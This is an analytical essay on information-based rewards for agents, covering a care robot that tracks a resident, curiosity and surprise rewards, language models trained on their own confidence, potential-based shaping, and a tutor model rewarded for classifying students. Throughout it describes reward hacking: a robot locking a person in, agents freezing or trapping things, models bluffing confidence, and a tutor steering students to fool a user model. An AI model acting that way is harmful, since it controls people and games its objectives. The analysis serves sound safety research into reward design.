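Suppose the robot has ten steps, starts with a 50/50 belief about which room the resident is in, and earns 1 point per bit. At each step it may look, lock the door of her room, do both or do neither. Each look deducts 0.3 points and reveals her room with certainty. Locking the door deducts 0.5 points once and keeps her where she is. If the door is unlocked, she changes rooms between steps with a probability of 0.3. There is no task reward, and later points count as much as earlier ones.

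If the robot has just seen her, then by the next step its belief has fallen to 0.7, and its entropy is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.881 bits.

The table gives the total for four policies, including the costs.

| Policy | Level reward | Gain reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Look once, at the last step | −9.3 | 0.7 | **0.7** |
| Look at every step | −3.0 | **5.9** | −2.0 |
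| Look once, then lock her in at once | **−0.8** | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under the level reward, looking at every step and locking her in both keep the entropy at zero, so the two policies differ only in cost. Ten looks cost 10 × 0.3 = 3.0, while one look and one lock cost 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the best policy is to lock her in at the first step. The robot knows exactly where she is, as the designer wanted, and it isn't mistaken about anything else.

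A fixed penalty for locking stops working if the task runs long enough. Over ten steps, the robot still scores higher by locking than by looking every time if the penalty is below 2.7 points. Over a hundred steps, the same is true of any penalty below 29.7. Letting the reward level off at 90% confidence wouldn't help either, because the robot's confidence drops to 70% after one step without a look.

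Under the gain reward, the first look earns 1 bit and each of the other nine earns 0.881:

1 + 9 × 0.881 − 10 × 0.3 = 5.9.

Locking her in would end this stream of reward, leaving 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. The robot therefore has no reason to imprison her, but it watches her at every step for as long as the task lasts. It would also get more reward if she were harder to predict. If she were equally likely to be in either room at each step, every look would yield a full bit and the total would rise to 7. A robot that could make her less predictable with little loss of reward, perhaps by calling her from one room to the other at random, would have a reason to do so.

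Lauri and colleagues give a related example, in which a robot tracks its own position. Moving quickly adds more uncertainty than moving slowly, but the robot's sensor then removes the same number of bits in either case. The level reward is higher for the slow move. The gain reward is the same for both, because it leaves out the uncertainty that the move added. Lauri and colleagues write that the gain reward is higher for the fast move, but their own definition makes it equal. They therefore prefer the level reward, which penalises the remaining uncertainty. In the flat example, that reward leads to the door being locked.

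Under the difference reward, any certainty the robot loses is subtracted and any it regains is added back. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total is the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end. This cancellation is related to theorems about bonuses that leave an agent's best policy unchanged. One look at the last step earns 1 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.7, and no policy can do better, since certainty requires at least one look. The resident gets nine steps of privacy, but the robot has no answer for the nurse who calls at step four. The result also depends on counting points equally no matter when they are earned. With a discount factor of 0.85, the late look is worth only 0.16 at the outset, and locking the resident in immediately, still worth 0.2, becomes the best policy again.

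### Expected free energy as a gain reward

Active inference is a framework from neuroscience that treats both perception and action as approximate Bayesian inference. Its agents choose policies that minimise expected free energy, which has one term for reaching preferred outcomes and another for gaining information. Supporters see deriving both terms from a single principle as an advantage because nobody has to choose how much weight to give to information.

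*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) relates expected free energy to the rewards above. It begins with problems in which an agent makes observations and then commits to a final choice, while the hidden state stays fixed. The expected free energy of an observation is its cost, minus the expected fall in entropy, plus the expected free energy of acting as well as possible afterwards. The expected free energy of the final choice is the negative of the expected task reward. Reversing the signs gives the standard planning equation for a ρ-POMDP with a gain reward. If the designer measures information in nats and does not discount later rewards, the weight on the gain reward is 1 and the best policies are the same under both equations.

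In one test, an agent had to pick the best of four options, which was worth 10 points while the others were worth 1. It could inspect an option with 80% accuracy, for half a point per inspection. Planning only two steps ahead and without an information reward, the agent picked the best option 69.6% of the time. Adding an information reward with a weight of 1 raised this to 87.3% and raised the agent's average score from 5.65 to 6.27. A weight of 100 raised the success rate to 99.8%, but the agent made over 12 inspections each time and its average score fell to 3.78.

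Cooper and Velasquez's conclusion that designers no longer need to search for the weight seems too strong. They enter task rewards directly, in points whose scale is arbitrary. If the designer multiplied every reward and cost by ten, an ordinary planner would behave as before, but information would count for a tenth as much relative to the task. Choosing the units therefore amounts to choosing the weight. (In bits, the same weight would be about 0.69, not the 1.44 they give.) In their own simulations of 100 randomly generated problems with two states, a weight of 1 was also close to the best in only 9% of cases when the agent planned one step ahead, and in 32% when it planned three steps ahead.

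### Models in which looking changes nothing

Cooper and Velasquez extend their proof to agents that move around between observations, such as a robot inspecting the parts of a structure. They still require that neither looking nor moving changes the hidden state, and they list cases that break this condition, including biopsies, moving prey and surveillance of an adversary. The condition also fails for the resident, because she walks about. If a designer used their reward in her case, the robot would gain 0.61 points and lose 0.3 for each look after the first, so it would look at every step.

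Most of what goes wrong in the flat would not appear if the hidden state were fixed. If the resident never moved, one look would permanently establish where they were, and the robot could never gain more than the 1 bit it lacked at the start. The gain and difference rewards would then be identical, and looking once, at the first step, would be optimal under all three rewards. Testing on such a problem would not reveal that one form of reward leads to endless watching and another to a locked door. Many standard test problems, including the tiger problem, keep the hidden state fixed while the agent gathers information.

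A weaker version of the assumption lets the state change, but not because of the agent. Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues use it for choosing between cameras in a shopping mall, reasoning that selecting a sensor cannot change the state, although their equivalence theorem does not depend on the assumption. Veiga and Renoux describe a group of models that also separate actions that affect the world from pure sensing actions, which affect only what the agent knows. In such a model, the agent can still watch endlessly, but it cannot lock the door unless the designer includes that among the actions that affect the world. The general ρ-POMDP can represent the locked door because it has no such restriction.

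The assumption that observation leaves the hidden state unchanged is reasonable for a fixed camera pointed at a machine, but much less safe for one pointed at a person. Cooper and Velasquez class security screening as a case where the assumption holds. That is true of the contents of a bag, but the bag's owner may choose another route next time. The resident who spent more time in the kitchen to avoid the camera reacted similarly. A planner that treats observation as pure sensing ignores such reactions, so it misjudges how much it will learn and cannot represent the disturbance it causes.

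## Becoming certain without learning: control, avoidance and false confidence

After its first look, the robot that locked the resident in stayed certain of where she was without observing anything more. An agent can lower its uncertainty by observing, but also by making the world more predictable, staying where nothing happens, or becoming confident without evidence. Which of these it is rewarded for depends on the information reward used.

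All the rewards in the previous section are given for observation. A robot could also become certain by making the world more predictable, for example by locking a door or nagging the resident into a fixed routine. As the ten-step example showed, a level reward favours this, a gain reward doesn't, and a difference reward does so only if early rewards count for more than late ones. Rewarding correct guesses doesn't prevent it either, since a robot that guesses the resident's room at every step is always right once she is locked in.

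The robot could also hide in an empty cupboard, where its sensors register the same darkness every minute. It would learn nothing there about which room the resident is in, so a reward based on its belief about her location wouldn't encourage hiding. A reward for predictable observations would encourage it, and so would a level reward if the robot's model of the world left the resident out.

A planner that applies Bayes' rule with a fixed model cannot become confident without grounds, because the rule determines its belief after each observation. A learning system can, if training also changes the part that produces its probabilities. Suppose that part comes to treat every noise from the pipes as proof that the resident is in the bedroom. The level reward rises, the gain reward is positive for each exaggerated conclusion, and the difference reward is positive for the overall change. Only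 a grounded reward gives the system nothing, because its guesses are still wrong.

### Fencing in the goat

In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for a reward that would lead an agent to explore and control its surroundings before anyone gave it a task. They compared three objectives using a picture of an agent outdoors, with trees, changing weather and a goat that wanders out of view.

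An agent that minimises the entropy of its next observation goes where the least is happening and avoids the goat. One that minimises the entropy of its belief finds the goat and keeps track of it, but has no reason to prevent changes it can predict. A third agent minimises the entropy of the states visited over time, which it estimates by averaging its beliefs over the episode. It finds the goat, builds a fence around it, and then builds a house to keep out the weather.

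The same differences appear in the flat if the resident again changes rooms with probability 0.3 at each step. The table gives the long-run entropy in bits under each objective, where lower is better.

| What the robot does | Next observation | Belief about her room | Rooms she occupies over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits in an empty cupboard | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Watches her at every step | 0.88 | 0 | 1 |
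| Locks her in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A free and perfect camera would remove the robot's incentive to lock the door under the belief objective, but not under the third objective, which penalises the resident's movement between rooms even when it is perfectly predictable. If she spent the same six hours of every day in the kitchen and the rest in the bedroom, the robot could always know where she was without looking, but the entropy of her location over time would still be 0.81 bits.

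Rhinehart and colleagues turn this objective into rewards for each step. Let bₜ be the agent's belief at step t, and b̄ the average of its beliefs so far in the episode. The reward they call niche creation is Σₛ bₜ(s) log b̄(s), which is high when the agent is certain now and its earlier beliefs agree. Their main reward, IC2, adds the entropy of the current belief to encourage exploration:

IC2 reward = Σₛ bₜ(s) [log b̄(s) − log bₜ(s)].

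The addition creates a loophole. The IC2 reward is never above zero, and it is zero whenever the current belief equals the average. A robot that has always known that the resident is in one locked room gets zero, but so does a robot that never looks for her and keeps a 50/50 belief all day. Niche creation would give the ignorant robot −1 bit at every step.

### Moving dots in two rooms

Rhinehart and colleagues built a small grid world called TwoRoom to test these rewards. The room on the left is empty, and two dots move around the room on the right. The world is five cells by five, and the agent sees only the three-by-three block around it. It can move, do nothing, or tag a dot within view, which stops the dot permanently. A neural network learns to form beliefs from the images, and a separate exploring policy collects data to improve the network.

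The comparison included a certainty reward (a level reward), an information gain reward and two rewards from earlier work. The surprise-minimising reward from *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) is higher for familiar observations, and the empowerment reward is higher for greater control over future observations. The reference points were an agent acting at random and a script that knew every dot's position. The results are averages over 100-step episodes, with three training runs for each learned reward.

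| Reward or policy | Dots stopped | Dots in view |
|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 66% |
| Niche creation plus information gain | 92% | 94% |
| Niche creation | 50% | 46% |
| Certainty | 6% | 1% |
| Information gain | 0% | 55% |
| Surprise minimisation | 25% | 27% |
| Empowerment | 0% | 46% |
| Random actions | 61% | 28% |
| Script with full knowledge | 98% | 91% |

The IC2 agents did not exploit the loophole. They found the dots and stopped nearly all of them, although nobody had rewarded them for it. But the task was easy enough for the random agent to reach 61%. The world is tiny, tagging is one of six actions, and a stopped dot never moves again. In a larger version with five dots, IC2 agents stopped 58% and random agents 27%.

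The information gain agents stopped none of the dots. An agent that was indifferent to stopping them would probably have stopped some by accident, as the random agent did. This suggests that the information gain agents had learned to leave the dots moving because a stationary dot provides no more information, which fits the calculation for the flat. In the larger version, however, they stopped 26% of the dots, about as many as the random agent.

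Going by the flat example, the certainty agents should have stopped the dots, but these agents hardly ever had a dot in view. Rhinehart and colleagues note that an agent has no incentive to control things its model fails to represent, and might as well stay still. Perhaps the network did not keep track of dots that were out of sight, so the agents could avoid losing reward just by keeping dots out of view, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

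They also tested the rewards in two three-dimensional worlds. In one, agents shared a room with a bouncing box. The IC2 agents tended to approach the box and freeze it. Agents rewarded for both niche creation and information gain tended to pin it against a wall without freezing it, so it kept bouncing in the gap. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the remaining movement earned extra information reward. In the other world, a shooting game, IC2 agents killed about 28 monsters per episode, as many as an agent trained on the game's own score. Information gain agents killed almost none. They turned until a monster was close and kept it in view.

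These experiments show that agents can learn by trial and error to use control as a way of becoming certain. They are weaker evidence about large systems, because those systems usually have other goals and controlling people is much harder than pressing a button. The agents in the experiments also had no reason to leave anything alone. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that robots with such rewards would probably learn to trap or disable one another, and that without safeguards an agent might trap or destroy living things. They add that an agent might cooperate instead if it estimated that cooperating would reduce its future uncertainty more.

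### Surprise and the dark room

In information theory, the surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability. Berseth and colleagues reward an agent at each step with log p(s), where s is the current state and p is a model fitted to the states the agent has seen so far in the episode. The agent therefore gets a higher reward when its state is less surprising, which encourages it to stay in familiar situations.

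This produces skilful behaviour in disruptive environments. In the video game Tetris, new blocks pile up unless the player clears them, and a full board is unusual. The agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing games, even though it was not rewarded for its score. Other agents learned to dodge fireballs in the game Doom, and simulated humanoids learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff. Agents rewarded for novelty did badly at the same tasks, because losing at Tetris or falling off a cliff provides new experiences.

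Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that in a static world their agent may find a trivial solution, such as doing nothing. Their method also assumes that the agent sees the whole state. When Rhinehart and colleagues applied the method to only what the agent could see in TwoRoom, the agent often hid in the empty room, where the moving dots could not surprise it.

Critics have long objected that some theories of the brain predict this kind of hiding. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things act to minimise surprise, or strictly a quantity that is never less than surprise. Critics ask why, if this is true, animals don't find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the problem in the form of a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

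Friston, as the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its sensations. A dark room has a low H(s), the entropy of the sensations alone, but the relevant quantity is H(s | m), the average surprise given the model m. An animal that evolved to expect food, light and company finds a dark room very surprising and leaves. Some cave-dwelling species stay in the dark because they evolved to expect it.

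Thornton, as the theorist, argues that if the theory allows any model, it can accommodate any behaviour and is true by definition, but if agents have no substantive model and respond only to raw sensations, they should go to the dark room. Clark, as the philosopher, accepts much of Friston's reply but worries that it can accommodate too much, because so much of the explanation depends on the model.

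Friston's reply relies on evolution having given animals expectations that make starving in the dark surprising. A robot has only the expectations that its designer or its training gives it, so the protection has to come from those. In SMiRL, the model comes from the agent's own recent experience. After an hour in a cupboard, such an agent would expect to be in a cupboard and would find a bright, busy kitchen surprising.

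Another reply is that an agent concerned with long-run surprise will explore now to predict better later. Seth, Millidge and colleagues make this argument in *Curious Inferences* (2020), responding to the psychologists Sun and Firestone, who had revived the objection. Their agent minimises expected free energy, which includes an information gain term. That term would bring the care robot out of the cupboard, but the same kind of term led the robot to watch the resident at every step. Sun and Firestone had also objected that people ride rollercoasters and read poetry without predicting any better afterwards. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain such cases in detail.

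### Rewarding a language model for its own confidence

In 2025, researchers began to reward language models much more directly for certainty. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Checking the answer requires a reference solution or some other test, which may not exist. The model's probabilities are always available, so researchers tried using them to reward the model for being sure of what it wrote.

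There are several versions. Some reward low entropy at each token. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) groups a model's answers to the same question by meaning, and aims for low entropy across the groups. Self-certainty measures how far the model is from treating all tokens as equally likely. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the model gives token v the probability p(v), self-certainty at one position is

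Σᵥ (1/V) log [(1/V) / p(v)],

and the reward is its average over the answer. The formula contains nothing about whether the answer is right.

The early results were good. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains on maths and science tests across several families of models. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that training on a single unlabelled example gave performance comparable to that of methods using large amounts of supervision. It attributes the improvement to better use of knowledge already in the model, not to new information.

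Some of the gains had little to do with reasoning. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separated correct answers from correctly formatted ones on a test of 500 maths problems. Over the first 20 training steps, answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 260 to 288, but correct answers in any format slipped from 291 to 289, so the model had mainly learned to format its answers. By step 40, only 261 were correct. (The paper's text gives 235, but the breakdown in its table adds up to 261.) In most of the models studied, words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of mind, became less frequent during training.

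Longer training could ruin a model's accuracy. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to maximise only its average self-certainty. Between steps 30 and 80, its self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while its accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. In another example, a model asked to list the divisors of 284 calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, checked its list repeatedly, and still left out 142. Its self-certainty was higher than that of an earlier version of the same model, so the extra checking had made it look more confident without correcting the mistake.

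Models can also become certain by writing less. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), certainty rewards cut the average response to programming problems from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps. The responses also became more repetitive, and the model's entropy fell sharply. A comparison model trained without a certainty reward still wrote about 5,300 tokens per response.

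### Why confidence drifts away from the truth

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the early gains and the later failures. They show that rewards based only on a model's own outputs strengthen the preferences it started with. In majority voting, the simplest case, the model answers a question many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one.

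Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, so the wrong answer wins the vote. If each round of training triples the odds of the winning answer, its probability rises from 60% to 82%, then 93%, then 98%. A model that started with 60% on the right answer would improve at the same rate. He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 if that answer stays in the majority and each round of training raises its probability. Real training steps usually change the odds less than in this example, but in the same direction.

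Confidence training therefore helps on questions where the answer the model gives most often is already right, and harms performance where that answer is wrong. He et al. checked this by training a model separately on each of 25 maths problems. In 22 cases the model became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

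How the model fails depends on the reward formula. If the reward is the probability of the whole answer, ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each score 0.35 and twenty score 0.12, so the model learns to be brief. If the reward is negative average entropy, the model can raise it by padding its answer with repetitive, predictable text. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty declined more slowly in these tests, but even with the most stable settings He and colleagues could find for majority voting, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

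Lu and colleagues propose a partial remedy. They rank the tokens in each answer from most to least certain and compare answers at ten points along the ranking, instead of rewarding average self-certainty. An answer must win at eight of the ten points to beat another answer, and must beat at least three quarters of its rivals to earn a reward. In one comparison, accuracy with this method peaked at 73.4% and ended at 72.7%, whereas with average self-certainty it peaked at 69.7% and ended at 62.7%. The reward still contains no information about which answer is correct, so a mistake that the model makes confidently and consistently can still earn it.

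External checks supply that information. He et al. give the examples of running a program and verifying a proof by computer, and report early evidence that training with such checks avoids the collapse. Where no automatic check exists, some examples labelled with correct answers may help. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) combines a self-certainty reward with training on labelled examples, and gives these examples more weight when an answer seems poorly grounded. Self-certainty then stays lower throughout training than when it is the only reward.

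Most of these experiments used models with at most a few billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. The reward lacks information about truth whatever the model's size, but how quickly the collapse happens does seem to depend on the model. He and colleagues find that collapse comes later when a model's initial confidence is a better guide to correctness, so a stronger model might benefit for longer, and that training on small sets of problems can avoid collapse altogether. In the maths experiments, the models worked from the question alone, so the results can't show whether a model with access to a search engine would become certain by searching or by bluffing.

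The method has already spread to robots. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) adds self-certainty about a robot's next action to rewards for completing parts of a task. The task rewards tie the total partly to the robot's progress on the task. Without them, a care robot that always went straight to the bedroom, certain of its next move, would earn the highest reward even if it never stopped to listen for the resident and the resident was in the kitchen.

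## Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

If a bonus has too much weight, an agent can neglect its task to collect the bonus. Adding rewards to guide learning is called shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) described potential-based shaping, a kind of bonus that leaves the best policy the same whatever its weight.

Suppose the care robot is learning to find its way along a corridor to the resident's door, and the designer gives it 1 point for every metre it moves closer. If moving away loses nothing, the robot can step forward and back all day, collecting a point each time. To prevent this, the designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential. Here the potential could be minus the distance to the door. The bonus for each move is then

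γφ(next state) − φ(present state),

where γ is the discount factor. A step back now takes away what the step forward brought, and a round trip earns exactly what the robot would have earned by standing still.

The proof is short. Each later bonus counts for less by a factor of γ, so the total over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + … = −φ(s₀).

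Every potential except the first appears twice in the sum with opposite signs, so it cancels. The first is the same for every policy, because they all start in the same state. The bonus therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. This assumes that the task has no fixed end, that γ is below 1 and that the potential is bounded, so that the last discounted potential shrinks to zero as the task continues.

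Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can make the best policy worse at the original task in some environment, apart from changes such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer needs to know more about that environment to be sure. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lacked this form.

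### Potentials on beliefs

The same cancellation works if the potential depends on the agent's belief. Eck, Soh and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, used this to improve planners that can simulate only a few steps ahead. If the planner looks k steps ahead, the bonuses add up to

γᵏφ(bₖ) − φ(b₀),

where b₀ is the present belief and bₖ is the belief at the end of the simulation. The second term is the same for every plan, but the first is not. It serves as a rough estimate of how useful the final belief would be for whatever comes after the simulation.

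Such a bonus can help a planner that looks only one reading ahead, which never started using the microphone that is right 60% of the time. If each reading loses 0.02 points and the designer adds a potential of 1 point per bit of certainty, the first reading now appears worth taking, because it lowers entropy by 0.024 bits on average. But the robot may also take readings that can't improve its decision.

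### Why the robot pays for a last look

The leftover term helps a planner with limited foresight, but it causes problems when the task itself ends. In the ten-step example, where the robot had no task reward, the difference reward led it to look once, at the last step. With no discounting, that reward is a potential-based bonus whose potential is minus the entropy, and the robot looks in order to raise the leftover term.

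Discounting makes the last look less attractive. Let the potential be 1 − H(b), which is 0 for a 50/50 belief and 1 for certainty, and let γ be 0.85. Being certain after ten steps is then worth 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20 at the start. A look at the last step loses about 0.07 after discounting, so the robot gains a net 0.13 by looking. Including γ in the bonus lowers the total for locking the resident in from 0.2, which made it the best policy at this discount factor, to −0.6.

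*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) shows that, over k steps, a policy that is best for the shaped reward falls short of the best possible task reward by at most 2γᵏ times the potential's largest absolute value. In this example, the limit is 0.39 points, and the robot loses 0.07.

A designer can remove the leftover term by setting the potential to zero when the task ends, so that the last bonus takes back whatever the agent had earned for being certain. Forbes and colleagues have a method of this kind, which cancels all earlier bonuses at the last step of each episode. Lidayan and colleagues consider it unsuitable for potentials that measure the value of information, because what an agent learns in one episode can help in the next. That objection is good if the robot is learning the layout of the flat, but weak if it is learning where the resident is at the moment, which will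 soon be out of date.

Without the leftover term, the robot's best policy is to do nothing, because it has no task reward to earn. A designer who wants the robot to have an answer when the nurse calls must therefore reward the answer as part of the task.

### Potentials on everything the agent has learned

Many curiosity bonuses depend on more than the current state, for example on how often the agent has been somewhere before. *Minding Motivation* (2025) describes such rewards as often complex and meant to work across many environments. To cover them, Lidayan and colleagues model an agent that doesn't know at first how its environment works.

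The model is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), whose state includes the agent's whole history of situations, actions and rewards. A learning algorithm is then a policy that chooses an action for each history. The best algorithm earns the most reward on average over the environments the agent might face, including the reward it earns while learning.

In one of their examples, a caterpillar hatches on a weed. It can eat the weed for a guaranteed reward, or spend energy crawling to a nearby bush, which has a 10% chance of being better. If future rewards count for enough, the caterpillar should check the bush, since it can stay if the food there is better and return to the weed for ever if it isn't.

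Lidayan and colleagues split what an agent can expect to earn into two parts. The value of opportunity is what it could expect from its present situation if it had learned nothing. The value of information is the extra it can expect because of what it has learned. (Their term covers information the agent already has, whereas Howard's price was for information it could still get.)

In the first version of the two-room problem, the best plan from a 50/50 belief is to listen once and act on the result. This plan is worth 8 − 1 = 7 points, which is the value of opportunity.

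| What the robot has heard | What it can now expect to earn | Value of opportunity | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| One sound | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Two sounds | 9.4 | 7 | 2.4 |
| One sound, then silence | 7 | 7 | 0 |

If the robot also recognised which radio programme the resident was listening to, this information would add nothing to the last column, however many bits it contained.

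This split helps explain why bonuses work in some settings and fail in others. Bonuses for information gain or for visiting new places are proxies for the value of information, so they mislead the agent when most of what it can learn is irrelevant to the task. A penalty for surprise is a proxy for low opportunity, on the assumption that unpredictable situations tend to be bad. Lidayan and colleagues point out that such a penalty suits a driverless taxi among erratic drivers. But if it also covered the changing adverts in Times Square, the taxi would make needless detours around the square.

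Their main theorem identifies the bonuses that are safe in every environment. If hₜ is the history at step t, the bonus must have the form

γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁).

This condition is necessary and sufficient for the best learning algorithm under the shaped reward to always be best under the real reward. It is sufficient because the potentials cancel as before. To show that it is necessary, Lidayan and colleagues take a bonus that departs from this form by Δ at one step, and construct an environment with two actions at that point. One action is better by Δ/2 under the real reward, but the bonus shifts the comparison by Δ in favour of the other, so the agent chooses the worse action.

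The theorem applies most directly to meta-learning, where one learning system trains another to learn. Ordinary training is harder to protect because it consists of many episodes, each leaving a final term that depends on what the agent has learned by then. A policy could get more reward by increasing that term instead of doing the task.

A second theorem deals with this for potentials that are bounded and never fall, such as the number of different rooms the robot has visited. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising. After that, the bonus can give no policy more than a tiny advantage, so the policy that is best for the shaped reward must be nearly best for the task. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. It also assumes that all episodes have the same length, although a designer can handle an episode that ends early by giving all the remaining bonuses at once.

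Certainty about where a person is does not satisfy this condition, because it falls whenever she might have moved. Even certainty about a fixed fact can fall for a while, as when the robot hears a sound and then silence. Lidayan and colleagues list information gain among the bonuses that fit their second theorem, but it seems to fit only if it is modified, for example by using the greatest certainty the agent has reached so far rather than its current certainty.

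### Slot machines, levers and a car in a valley

Lidayan and colleagues tested the theorems on three small problems. In the first, one system trained another to play a game with two slot machines, which paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The player had ten pulls and did not know which machine was which. The designers added a bonus based on how often the player had pulled whichever machine paid out first.

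When the designers used this number as a potential, it helped the player learn sooner to stick with a winning machine, and training still reached the best strategy. But when they used it directly as a reward and the worse machine happened to pay out first, the player earned more total reward by continuing to pull that machine, whatever happened afterwards.

In the second problem, only one of 100 levers gave a reward, which was 10 points per pull. When the potential was the number of different levers tried, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus, then settled on the right one. Another agent received a bonus of ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls. If entropy is in nats, this bonus is 23 points per step when the last ten pulls were all of different levers, more than twice what the right lever gives. That agent kept switching between the right lever and others, which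 it pulled for variety. Its shaped reward was higher than if it had always pulled the right lever, but its real reward was lower.

The last problem, Mountain Car, is a standard test in which a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up to a flag, so it has to build momentum by first driving up the opposite slope. The car loses a point at every step, and an episode ends when it reaches the flag or after 200 steps.

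| Bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance from the bottom of the valley, paid at every step | The car climbed higher early on, but later avoided the flag, because reaching it would have stopped the bonus |
| The same distance, used as a potential | The best policy was unchanged, but the car learned no better than without a bonus |
| The greatest distance reached so far in training, used as a potential | The car explored further sooner and reached the flag sooner |

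A safe bonus may be useless, as the middle row shows. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the car lost its bonus each time it rolled back, even though rolling back is part of the solution. The greatest distance the car has reached so far doesn't fall when it rolls back, so this distance measures what the car has learned about climbing. The researchers smoothed this number over time because the car sometimes reached a new height by luck before it could do so reliably.

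These are toy problems in which the designers could easily see what the agent needed to learn, but they show that the same measurement can help or harm depending on how it enters the reward. The car that avoided the flag is like a care robot that puts off delivering the medicine because delivery would end its search for the resident.

### A tutor rewarded for working out its student

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to language models. The goal was for a model to learn during the conversation what kind of person it was talking to, without a profile beforehand. A reward at the end of the conversation gives little guidance about which early questions were useful. If most users in the training data are of one type, the model may also learn to treat everyone as that type.

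In the main example, a tutor model teaches a topic to a student who prefers either hands-on activities or stories. A second model simulates the student, a third scores the finished conversation, and a fourth, the user model, estimates the student's type after every turn. All four are Google Gemma models. The user model has 7 billion parameters and the others have 2 billion each.

If the tutor asks how the student likes to learn and the student mentions stories, the user model's belief might move from 50% to 90% for stories. Wan and colleagues rewarded the tutor for such changes. They compared three measures of how good the user model's belief b was:

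- accuracy, the probability that b gives to the student's true type, minus what a uniform guess would give;
- log accuracy, the logarithm of that probability, plus a constant that makes a uniform guess score zero;
- negative entropy, plus the same constant.

The first two are grounded rewards because they compare the belief with the student's true type. The third depends only on the user model's confidence. Suppose the user model assigns a 95% probability to hands-on activities. The scores are as follows, with the last two rows in bits.

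| Measure | Student really prefers hands-on activities | Student really prefers stories |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Log accuracy | 0.93 | −3.32 |
| Negative entropy | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If the user model's probabilities are reliable, so that it is right in 95% of such cases, log accuracy also averages 0.71. Grounding therefore makes a difference on average only when the probabilities are unreliable, and a tutor can learn to make them unreliable by how it steers the conversation.

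That appears to have happened. With entropy rewards, the tutor did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. It insisted on hands-on activities even after a student had said they preferred stories. Wan and colleagues call this controlling behaviour, and suggest that the tutor was trying to get the user model to classify the student as one type instead of adapting to the student's real type. The simulated students probably made this easier, because they seem to have readily agreed to whatever the tutor suggested. A real student might object more, but might also give in.

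Each measure can be used as a level reward, which is paid in full at every turn, or as a potential, which rewards only improvement. Level rewards led to longer conversations. This is expected because each measure is positive once the user model does better than chance, so every extra turn brings more reward. With a potential, a tutor that has already identified the student gains nothing by continuing to talk.

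Wan and colleagues had Google's Gemini model compare pairs of conversations and choose the better one. All the accuracy-based rewards made the tutor significantly better at adapting to the student than a baseline trained without a curiosity reward. However, the curiosity rewards tended to lower the quality of the conversations, although potentials lowered it less than level rewards did. The exception was log accuracy as a potential, which scored significantly higher on quality than the baseline and every other curiosity reward. Wan and colleagues state in the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version that their method maintains conversation quality, but this seems to depend on choosing the right reward.

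Wan and colleagues also trained an adviser to recommend exercise to simulated users who differed in age, personality, injuries and other respects. The adviser earned its task reward only if its recommendation matched the one the user's profile called for. Its success rate was 54% before reinforcement learning, 68.5% after training with the task reward alone, and up to 87.5% with a curiosity reward. They suspect the adviser trained without curiosity had memorised links between superficial details and recommendations, which didn't carry over to new users.

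Even with the ungrounded entropy reward used as a potential, the adviser reached about 84% on this task, probably because the task reward was grounded. Misleading the user model about someone's injuries would not have helped the adviser choose the right exercise. The tutor's task reward lacked this safeguard because the model that scored its conversations did not take the student's type into account.

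All of this depends on knowing each user's true type. The designers of a simulation know it because they chose it, but a company training on conversations with real people usually doesn't. The company could ask people about themselves and use their answers as labels, but that means collecting more personal data. If it relies on the user model's certainty instead, the reward is again ungrounded.

### What shaping cannot fix

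The guarantee applies to whatever policy earns the most task reward, even if that policy is bad. In the tutoring experiment, the baseline learned a teaching style called "role-playing video". The model judging the conversations scored this style highly, although no student preferred it. If that style was the best way to earn the task reward, it would still have been the best with a perfect potential-based bonus.

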